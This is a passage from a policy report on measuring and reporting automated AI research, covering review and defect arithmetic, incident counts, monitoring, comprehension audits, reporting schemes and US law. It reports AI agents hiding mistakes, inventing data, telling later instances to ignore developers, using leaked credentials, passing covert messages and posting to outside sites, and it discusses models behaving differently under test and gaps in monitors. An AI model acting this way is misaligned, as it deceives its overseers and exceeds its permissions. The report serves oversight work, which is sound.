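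In an invented example, a company's output triples but its review time stays fixed at 680 hours a month. One change in ten contains a defect. A thorough review takes an hour and catches 80% of defects, while a quick review takes 12 minutes and catches 30%. Someone eventually finds every defect that gets through.

| Review | Changes before | Defects found after release | Changes after output triples | Defects found after release | Defect rate in both periods |
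|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 600 | 12 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Quick | 400 | 28 | 1,400 | 98 | 7% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 3,000 | 226 (7.5%) | |

Output triples, but the number of defects found after release rises more than fivefold. Reviewers now catch only a quarter of all defects instead of 60%, though they may seem to be doing better because they catch 74 a month instead of 60. The defect rate at each level of review doesn't change. A company that published the rate only for thoroughly reviewed work would therefore report no change, so it also has to publish how much work gets each level of review.

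If the company adds an AI reviewer that catches a third of the defects that would otherwise get through, the total falls to about 151, or 5% of changes, which is still worse than before. If the agents instead made half as many errors, the share of changes with a defect after release would be 3.8%, slightly lower than at the start, but the number of defects would still rise from 40 to 113. A single defect in the code that trains the next model could matter more than all the others, so the figures also have to be broken down by severity.

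Real data would be harder to interpret, because people find some defects late or never. If people found only half the defects in unreviewed work before the company filed its figures, that work would seem to have a defect rate of 5%, and skipping review would look better than doing a quick one. Staff may also choose the riskiest changes for thorough review, which would make thorough review look less effective than it is. To correct for both problems, the company could have experts thoroughly review a small random sample of all changes, including unreviewed ones.

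Chan and colleagues point out that companies may define defects differently, especially in scientific analyses, and that many pieces of work are made partly by people and partly by AI. Existing checks may also be better at finding the mistakes people tend to make than those AI tends to make.

### Incidents and OpenAI's disclosures

Metric 10 counts the times AI tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or hiding its misbehaviour. For each incident, the company would record what happened, which model and task were involved, how much autonomy the AI had, how staff found out and how much damage the attempt did or could have done. It would also assess whether the AI was pursuing a goal or acted for another reason, such as misunderstanding its instructions.

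A rise in reported incidents can mean that more incidents occurred or that the company detected a larger share of them. Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year and the company detects 20% of them. The next year, 60 occur and it detects half. Reported incidents rise from 20 to 30, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. A company that is punished for a higher count also has a reason to search less thoroughly. Companies should therefore report the number of incidents together with the amount of agent activity, the share of it they monitored and any changes to their detection methods.

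On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models during training and evaluation. Two involved the summaries that models write of their own work and later read to continue a task. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training that instructed later instances to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In the other case, 27 summaries by an unreleased model of the GPT-6 Astra family included instructions to ignore the developer's messages.

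Another model found an exposed access key in a public code repository, used it without authorisation and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes the remaining cases, in which models in separate training samples used an internal file store as a message board without permission, and a group of agents uploaded a workbook to a public website although their instructions allowed only local files.

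OpenAI warned that these are individual examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (News, 2026) adds that OpenAI called them an initial set rather than a full account of known problems. A government therefore can't use the number six as an indicator. The share of summaries with notes about hiding mistakes or inventing data is more useful. It was roughly 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and much smaller for GPT-6 Astra. Because this is a share of all summaries, OpenAI can repeat the measurement with later models, as long as it searches the summaries the same way and later models do not become better at disguising such notes.

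OpenAI also introduced a procedure for future cases that lets any employee flag a suspected incident for its safety and alignment teams. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other organisations, can take longer, and legal or security concerns can also delay details. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company acted voluntarily because the industry has no disclosure standard.

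The deadlines are short, but they help only after someone has noticed and flagged an incident, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. Earlier that month, outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed did not clearly require it to report the incident. A public count of incidents might have omitted this one if outside researchers had not found it.

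### Tests of models and of safeguards

Companies can also test for bad behaviour before it causes an incident. Metric 4 is how readily, in research settings, a model deceives, sabotages work or cheats to get a high score. Many companies already run such tests and publish some results. A worse score means people have to watch the model more closely. A better score is harder to interpret, because frontier models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The tests also share the weaknesses of research benchmarks, such as leaked answers and simplified tasks. If test scores improve while real incidents per unit of agent activity increase, the incidents deserve more weight.

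Metric 3 measures how often the company's usual safeguards catch an AI system trying to subvert research. Testers tell the system to do this in an isolated copy of the research environment. The result doesn't show how often AI would misbehave without being told to, or whether staff use the same safeguards on every real project. Chan and colleagues rate the test as fairly difficult to set up, because it has to resemble the company's own systems. They consider the overall percentage caught much less sensitive than a breakdown by method, which could help an attacker.

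The number of trials also matters. If safeguards catch all 50 staged attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. With enough trials, the measured detection rate would help to interpret the incident count. In the earlier example, a company that knew it had detected 20% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second could have calculated that the real number fell from 100 to 60. This calculation assumes that staged misconduct is about as easy to detect as real misconduct, which may not be true if a model is deliberately hiding what it does.

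### Monitoring and the computing power it uses

The day after OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic published figures on how it watches its own research agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the measures Anthropic proposed for all companies: how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often agents' behaviour is flagged.

At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. According to Mint, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

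This is extensive monitoring, but people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. They may see only 50 a week because only 50 are serious, or because staff can't handle more. Anthropic could check by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the automated review dismissed. If they found two serious cases among 1,000, the system would be missing around 200 a week. The block rate is just as ambiguous, because it can rise when agents behave worse, when the company tightens its rules or when staff give agents riskier tasks.

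News reports describe the Anthropic computing figures mentioned earlier in different ways. Ghaffary and Scripps News both report that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring. Mint and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, use the broader term "safety work", which would also include research on how to make models safer, and apply the 12% only to research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the 12% as the share of research computing power that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work at all.

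The reports give 6% for the week of 13 to 20 July, but that figure most likely covers more than monitoring. Soni adds that Anthropic considers its figures conservative, because it counted computing power as capability work if that power helped safety and capabilities equally. A regulator that wants to know how much computing power a company uses to monitor its agents would have to ask for that figure separately.

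It should also compare the computing power used for monitoring with the amount agents use. Suppose a company has 100 units of research computing power, of which agents use 10 and monitoring uses 1. A year later it has 200 units, of which agents use 40 and monitoring uses 2. Monitoring is 1% of the total in both years, but it has fallen from 10% to 5% of what agents use. Even this ratio can mislead, because a more efficient monitor may catch as much with less computing power.

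### Examining the people responsible

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues raised the more basic objection that none of these metrics comes with a value at which a company must stop. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed one for the figures it publishes. The published figures also do not measure whether staff understand the work. For example, OpenAI reports how often people intervene in agents' tasks, but it counts reading the code and correcting a mistake the same as seeing an error message and telling the agent to try again.

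They propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question staff about a piece of research in much the same way as examiners question a student about a thesis. An audit would have several steps:

1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, partly at random and partly because something suggests that nobody has looked at it closely. They study it before telling the team.
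2. The team attends a meeting at short notice, for at most about 90 minutes. Its members may use software to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.
3. The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the work. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain it.
4. The work passes, passes on conditions or fails. After a failure, the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on the work until the auditors have confirmed that the team understands it.

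Staff would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions, and to know the results well. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably. The company could appeal a poor result but could not punish individuals for it. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release systems and would have to withdraw the affected ones.

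A small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Measuring a trend is harder. If 4 out of 17 audits fail, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 50%, so a company could not tell from one quarter to the next whether understanding had improved.

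Unlike metrics alone, the audits give companies a definite reason to stop, but they still depend on judgement. Auditors have to decide which gaps in knowledge are serious, and someone has to decide how many failures justify a wider halt. Understanding is easier to examine than the danger of an intelligence explosion, but it is only part of what a government would worry about, since a team could understand its work perfectly and still build something dangerous. One AI researcher in a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion.

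No company has tried these audits yet. Auditors would need roughly the expertise of the people they question, and few such experts work outside the companies. Some researchers want to automate AI research fully, without human inspection, and might consider the requirement an obstacle to progress. Bodkin and colleagues reply that even these researchers admit safety is an unsolved problem, so AI review should not yet replace human understanding.

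The requirement would also become harder to meet as agents did more of the work. A team whose agents tripled their output would have to make that output easier to understand, spend more time studying it or accept less of it. Any of these would slow a company down compared with rivals that had no audits, so Bodkin and colleagues think an outside mandate on all companies would be the strongest protection against companies weakening the audits.

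## What a company's report to government should contain

A government that wants figures on automated research has to decide which companies must report, what they must report and who may read it. The main proposals of 2026 differ most on whether the law should require companies to report the figures and whether the public should see them.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed scheme, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It adapts the reports that companies listed on American stock exchanges file every quarter and after important events. The largest AI developers would file confidential quarterly figures on the automation of their research and report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

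In the same month, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed nearly the opposite in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want companies to publish such figures but do not recommend requiring it by law. They would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require transparency only about how companies manage the risks, what incidents occur, and which values and rules companies train their models to follow.

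Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive metrics, perhaps as industry-wide totals. The British government relies on persuasion for now. In the 10 Downing Street press release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly. Inc. Russia reports that the AI Security Institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards that will cover transparency about automated research.

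*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposed a more general scheme in which developers would report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The newer proposals differ mainly in how much information each group would receive.

### Voluntary or compulsory

Fist and colleagues hope to revive companies' earlier habit of publishing technical details about their models. In 2020, OpenAI described the design, data and training method of its model GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how a model's performance depends on its size, data and computing power. Companies have since become more secretive. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2024 many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the computing power used in their main training runs.

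Asking companies to resume publishing voluntarily probably won't be enough, because a company that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. Voluntary publication also tends to be selective. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unpublished. ARI wants reporting to be mandatory and uniform because the evidence comes from internal deployments, which developers have an incentive to keep private.

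There is still a case for the voluntary approach. Fist and colleagues want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They also point out that published data would let outside experts study the trends and perhaps notice things that officials miss. A government could require a small set of confidential figures and encourage companies to publish more.

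### Which companies

ARI would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Only the largest training runs reach 10^26 operations today. Unreleased models would count too.

The thresholds keep the burden off small companies. If a reporting team costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would equal 5% of the training budget of a company at ARI's spending threshold, but only 0.05% for a company that spends $10 billion on training.

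ARI acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability. If efficiency triples every year, then in two years a company could match today's 10^26-operation model with a ninth of the computing power, and would not have to report. ARI therefore wants the regulator to review the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

Both tests concern only training. A company that spent $1 billion running research agents on a rented or downloaded model, and only $50 million on training, would not have to report, even though it might be automating AI research faster than anyone else. A third test, based on spending on research agents, would cover such a company. The law should also count the spending of a whole corporate group, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by moving its agents to a subsidiary.

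### Which figures

ARI prioritizes figures that an outsider can check against records. Its main example is the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work their agents had done, but only as a supplement.

It would be better to require companies to report both figures an auditor can confirm and important figures they can only estimate, with the estimates labeled. It is sensible to trust the confirmed figures more, but they can miss important changes. An auditor can confirm from the logs that agents used 14% of a company's computing power, but efficiency gains can keep that share from rising as automation increases. How much AI has sped up progress matters more, and companies can only estimate it.

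Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing costs as a share of research spending. They rate all four as at least moderately sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish them unprompted. They consider benchmark scores and staff surveys less sensitive.

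Fist and colleagues propose a much longer list. Among other things, they want companies to compare the computing power used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, report how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They also ask for a breakdown of what drives progress, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This training has been a major source of recent gains, but outsiders have a poor understanding of how much more progress comes from doing more of it.

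ARI would also require each filing to describe how well people oversee the research. The regulator would judge this by conditions that include:

- whether people can and do step in before an AI system's output enters other work
- whether the amount and speed of the output leave time to assess each action properly
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
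- whether the review procedures keep people in control of decisions AI would otherwise make alone

A company could easily answer yes to all of these questions, so ARI pairs them with a number, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. The time available to review each output would also be useful. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day and agents produce 1,200 outputs a day, the reviewers have three minutes per output. A company would find it hard to claim that three minutes are enough to assess a change to a training method.

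Whenever a company finishes a large training run, a government could also ask it to report which parts of the data, code and training method AI agents produced and who checked them. This would help the government track how much each generation of AI shapes the next, which is a concern of the AI Security Institute.

Some figures, such as those from screen-monitoring software, raise concerns about staff privacy. Chan and colleagues note that disclosing salaries could also create friction between coworkers. A government doesn't need data on individuals. It could accept only figures for groups of at least ten people, because even an average can expose someone in a team of three. ARI would require companies to keep internal records in case the regulator wants to examine them, so the law would also have to limit which records about staff companies keep.

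### Whose definitions

If companies use their own definitions, a government gets figures quickly, and each company can choose measures that suit its work. But officials can't use those figures to compare companies, as is already the case with Anthropic's and OpenAI's current figures. If the regulator writes all the definitions, the figures are easier to compare, but a bad definition affects every company's figures, and companies learn how to make their figures look good.

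ARI proposes that the law set four broad categories of disclosure and that the regulator decide the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. It intends the categories to remain usable even if companies start to develop AI very differently. But ARI names only one of the four categories ("safety, evaluation and oversight"), so it leaves much of the hardest work to officials.

It seems best for every company to report a short list of figures under common definitions, and to be allowed to add its own preferred measures with an explanation. If a company has not measured something on the list, it should have to write "not measured" and give the reason, since a blank could also mean zero.

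Definitions will have to change as the research does, and these changes can hide a trend. If a company reports an automation share of 30% under the old definition and 24% under a new one three months later, automation seems to have fallen. But if the new definition would have given 22% in the earlier quarter, the share rose. Companies should report figures under both definitions in the quarter when a change takes effect.

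### How often

ARI's quarterly reports are a compromise. Annual reports would come too late if new models appear every month or two, and in monthly reports the measurement error would often be larger than the change since the last report.

If companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file, officials learn about events from the start of that quarter more than four months after they happen. Software can calculate within days how much computing power a company used, so companies could file those figures first and send surveys and samples of defects later.

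Between quarterly reports, ARI relies on notices of material change. Each notice would contain auditable measures of the change and describe any response it triggered under the company's safety framework, which is its published plan for managing severe risks. Notice of a change discovered on a Thursday would be due by the following Wednesday. Deciding which changes are material is the difficult part. If companies decide for themselves, they may report too little, or protect themselves by sending officials too many notices.

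A numerical rule would be clearer, but it has to allow for measurement error. If a company measures its automation share every month with a typical error of 3 points, there is about a 12% chance that the next measurement will be at least 5 points higher even if nothing has changed. A 5-point rule would therefore produce one or two false notices a year. A 10-point rule would produce one about every nine years, but it would also miss a steady rise of 4 points a month, so the rule should also compare each measurement with the last quarterly report.

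Some important changes cannot be reported as numbers, so a company should also have to file a notice when it removes a human approval step, gives its researchers a much more capable internal model, or discovers a serious mistake in an earlier report. Dangerous incidents need a separate procedure because officials may have to respond within hours.

ARI's four-day reporting period starts when the company discovers the change, so a company that rarely checks its own figures can report later. Each notice should state both when the change began and when the company discovered it, and the regulator should set a minimum frequency for the checks.

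### Who receives the reports

ARI would let Congress choose between a single authority, such as the Department of Commerce, and several federal bodies. Fist and colleagues want Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to become the government's main source of AI expertise, with a budget of at least $84 million a year and direct access to a senior official. If five companies each reported ten figures a quarter, that would be only 200 figures a year, so CAISI would need the money mainly for people who can interpret them.

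A company may be franker with a technical body than with one that can punish it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation because they fear government intervention. To reduce this fear, ARI would protect companies that correct honest mistakes and would never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself. It would still penalise companies that knowingly make false statements or fail to keep the required records. The findings could also lead to stricter reporting or count against a company's compliance with its own safety framework, because a government could not rule this out without giving up the use of the reports.

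Storing the secrets of every leading developer in one office would also attract spies. Government systems are vulnerable to attack, and 10 Downing Street mentions a recent one on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. ARI would require security proportionate to the filings' sensitivity and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, but the exemption would not prevent theft.

The best protection against theft is to collect less information worth stealing. A company can report that efficiency improved fourfold without explaining how, and its filing never needs to include code or a model. The supporting records can stay at the company, where examiners can inspect them under supervision. Someone who stole the filings would still get valuable information about how much computing power each company has and how it divides that power, but would not learn how to build a better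 model.

### What the public sees

Under tiered access, each reader gets only the figures they have a good reason to see. The public might see some figures, the agency more, and examiners the underlying records when they visit the company. ARI would require public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. The government would also publish industry-wide reports.

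Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They also think each company's use of automation matters enough to the public to outweigh commercial concerns. They make an exception for some details of recent breakthroughs, particularly where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge.

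The argument about general technical facts is convincing, but it applies less well to a figure such as how much faster a particular company's research has become. A rival that learned of a large speed-up might cut its own reviews to catch up. Keeping such figures confidential would not remove this danger entirely, because officials who saw them might decide that their country had to move faster. But it would at least avoid a public ranking of companies each quarter by how much of their research they have automated.

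Officials may fail to act on a confidential report, and nobody outside would know they had been warned. The public therefore needs enough information to ask questions. Publishing each company's oversight figures, but only broad ranges for automation and acceleration, would provide much of that information. It would also give rival companies a reason to look careful rather than fast. Because companies might approve work without reading it to raise their review rates, the public should see defect rates as well.

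Industry totals or averages could inform the public without exposing any one company, but they work much better with hundreds of companies than with three or four. For example, AI might lead 26%, 40% and 24% of the research at three companies, and the government might publish the average, 30%. If the first company has already announced its figure, as Anthropic has done, the second can work out the third's. The three shares must add up to 90, so the second company subtracts 26 and its own 40 to get 24.

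Adding a fourth company to the published total hides each company's figure only a little better if one company is much larger than the rest. Suppose four companies use 60, 25, 10 and 5 million chip-hours (one chip running for an hour) on research agents, so the published total is 100 million. The second-largest company can subtract its own 25 million and see that the others use 75 million. If it guesses that the two smallest use 10 to 20 million together, it can estimate that the largest uses 55 to 65 million. Readers can also estimate a new company's figure when it starts reporting, because the total rises by roughly that amount.

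Statistical offices have the same problem in industries with few firms and often withhold such totals. For AI, the government could publish a range instead. If it had announced that the average was between 25% and 35%, the second company in the first example could have concluded only that the third company's figure was between 9% and 39%. The government could also publish exact figures a year late, when they are less useful to rivals, although they would then be less useful to the public too.

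### A specimen quarterly filing

The following filing covers January to March 2027 for Northmere, an invented company. "Agency" means that only the government body that receives the filing may see the figure. The uncertainty is a 95% range where the company can calculate one.

| Line and definition | This quarter | Previous quarter | Uncertainty | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research computing power: chip-hours for training, experiments and research agents | 400 million | 350 million | ±1% | Agency |
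| 2. Agents' share: part of line 1 used to run AI that does research | 14% | 10% | ±1 point | Agency; industry range public |
| 3. AI-led work: share of research, weighted by the hours people would have needed, that AI mostly completed from a high-level request | 38% | 27% | ±6 points | Agency; industry range public |
| 4. AI-written changes to research and training code | 100,000 | 60,000 | ±1% | Agency |
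| 5. Share of line 4 that a person read before use | 40% | 60% | ±2 points | Public |
| 6. Serious defects: share found when experts thoroughly checked 400 random changes from line 4 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1% to 5%; previously 1% to 4% | Public |
| 7. High-stakes decisions that followed AI's recommendation largely unchanged | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Depends on staff's judgement | Agency |
| 8. Attempts by AI to subvert research, found by monitoring 90% of agent activity in both quarters | 9 | 6 | Number missed unknown | Count public; details agency |
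| 9. Lead of the best internal model over the best public one, in points on a capability index | 6 | 3 | ±2 points | Agency |
| 10. Acceleration due to AI (company's own estimate) | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 to 2.4; previously 1.0 to 2.1 | Agency |

An official could conclude that Northmere relies on agents much more than it did three months earlier. The agents' computing use rose 60%, from 35 million to 56 million chip-hours, while total computing power grew by only 14%. AI-led work also rose by more than measurement error can easily explain, though the true increase could be from about 3 to 19 points.

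Oversight has not kept up with the amount of code. Staff read 40,000 AI-written changes, up from 36,000 the previous quarter, but the number nobody read rose from 24,000 to 60,000. The public would see only that the share read had dropped from 60% to 40%, and might wrongly conclude that staff had become lazier. The agency could prevent this by also publishing the growth rate of changes, without giving the number itself.

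Experts found 10 serious defects in this quarter's sample and 8 in last quarter's, a difference too small to establish that the code got worse. But even if the rate had stayed at 2%, the expected number of serious defects would have risen from 1,200 to 2,000 because there was much more code. Attempts at subversion rose by half, slightly less than the agents' use of computing power, so there is no sign that agents misbehaved more often. With so few incidents, a real change in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

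The filing would be weak evidence that AI progress was speeding up, because the two ranges for acceleration overlap almost completely and both are the company's own estimates. The internal model's 6-point lead is more informative. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year, that lead is about five months of progress, which a test of Northmere's public model would miss.

The official still could not tell whether people or agents had come up with the best ideas, or whether the 60,000 unread changes included any that affected the next model. They also could not rank Northmere against its rivals without definitions shared across companies. The figures would mainly help the official decide what to ask about next, which should probably be the unread changes.

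### A specimen notice of material change

Six weeks after the quarter ended, Northmere files this notice:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Agents started 48% of experiments without a person's approval, up from 15% in March |
| Cause | On 19 April, Northmere allowed agents to start any experiment of up to 10,000 chip-hours |
| Discovery | Routine check on Thursday, 6 May |
| Filing date | Wednesday, 12 May |
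| Scale | These experiments used 6% of the computing power for experiments, up from 2% |
| Response | The company's safety framework requires a review above 40%. Until it ends, people must approve experiments of more than 1,000 chip-hours |
| Not yet known | Whether any of these experiments influenced the next model |
| Next update | 26 May |
| Who may see it | Agency; public summary in the next quarterly report |

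A reader could conclude that Northmere had loosened a control more than it intended and then partly restored it. The 48% is less alarming than it sounds because most of these experiments were small, though even a small experiment could cause harm, since it can lead to a change in how the company trains its next model. The notice contains no evidence that any agent misbehaved.

The dates are at least as informative as the percentages. The agency heard about the change 23 days after it took effect, because Northmere took 17 days to notice what had happened and another six to file. Cutting the filing deadline from four business days to two would therefore have helped much less than checking the figures every week. The regulator could have done better still by requiring notice before 19 April, since Northmere itself had decided to loosen the rule.

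## What United States law and pending bills require

No United States law requires a company to report how much of its AI research AI does, how much this speeds up progress or how much of the work people check. The main bills before Congress in 2026 would not require it either. But some of these laws and bills cover internal deployment, and small amendments could make them require most of the figures in a filing like Northmere's.

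### A duty that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 briefly required frontier developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report on their training runs, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The duty applied during training, whether or not a company released the model. Companies did not have to report on the use of AI in research.

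In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order had relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, so a later president could bring the duty back just as quickly. But an executive order is a poor basis for indicators, which are useful mainly when companies measure them the same way for years. If the next president may end the duty, a company has little reason to build a measuring system, and an agency has little reason to hire people who can interpret the results. A statute is harder to undo, because repeal takes both chambers of Congress and normally the president's approval.

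SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law in court with arguments that could endanger AI transparency laws in general, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

### California's summaries of risk from internal use

California has the country's first law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

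The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) places its heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to BillTrack50. These developers must publish a safety framework, which must also cover risk from internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An analysis by the California Legislature gives the schedule as every three months, or another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and Plural Policy notes that the state's public records law does not apply to them.

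These summaries are the closest thing now in force to a regular report on internal deployment. But they concern the risk of a catastrophe, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. They don't have to include research figures. Northmere could write that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low because people approve all large experiments. The state would not learn that AI leads 38% of the company's research, or that nobody had read 60,000 of the changes AI made to its code.

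Even an accurate summary can leave out what an official would most want to know. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out the company's central estimate of the speed-up.

The Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it is better suited to receiving accident reports than estimates of how fast research is going. It must publish annual reports from January 2027, but these will cover safety incidents in anonymised form, so the public will probably learn little from the internal-use summaries.

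California prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a large developer that fails to file a required document or follow its own published framework.

The last of these gives California an indirect way to enforce commitments tied to an indicator. If a company promises in its framework to conduct a safety review once AI leads more than 40% of its research, skipping the review would break the law. However, the company decides what to promise, and it can change the promise as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

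Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a similar breach would have to qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### New York, Illinois and outside audits

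New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with SB 53, similar state bills and international rules. All of them require or commit companies to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and reduce those risks. The common duties CSIS lists do not include regular reports on internal use or figures on automated research.

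New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours. Companies that make false statements or fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations.

Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. California's law requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor, and according to CSIS, so does New York's. Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, does require outside assessments. An auditor can make a company's figures more trustworthy but usually can't supply figures the company never collected. If a company's framework contains no measure of automation, an audit of whether the company followed it won't produce one.

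California has taken up auditing in separate bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Both bills concern who checks a company's claims, and neither would add automated research to the subjects the company must report on.

CSIS observes that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already do, have become law. The bill Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, a requirement absent from all the newer state bills CSIS examined. The idea of letting the government stop a model has come back in Congress.

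### Who would report under the FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It divides companies into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
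| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; file a summary of risk from internal use every three months |
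| Very large | Over the same period, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months |

The revenue and spending tests include affiliated companies, but a company that only rents someone else's model would still be exempt. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the thresholds should fall as efficiency rises.

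Companies would have to publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others, so the public reports would not cover models that a company keeps for itself. The quarterly summaries would cover internal use. Under the bill's text, companies would file these summaries confidentially with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, although Transformer describes them as published. Like California's, they would summarize catastrophic risk, and the bill does not mention automated research or recursive self-improvement.

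The federal summaries could still become more informative than California's. A company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas California lets it choose any reasonable schedule. The Under Secretary could also set the format of the filings, although a company might object that this power does not extend to requiring new measurements.

Very large developers would have to respond to the Under Secretary within 30 days of each verifier's report and include any additional information that regulations require. Officials could probably use this clause to obtain figures on automated research from these companies, though perhaps only twice a year. They could also order an extra assessment whenever risk changed significantly, for example after a company let agents start experiments without approval.

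The bill's incident rules are broader than California's. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of discovering it, though it discovered the breach late.

### False reports and the power to suspend development

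Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that failed to file its quarterly summary could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It is less clear whether the bill would penalize a false summary, because its ban on knowingly false statements by developers applies to the public report on each model and does not mention the confidential summaries. A separate penalty applies to misrepresentations in very large developers' responses to their verifiers.

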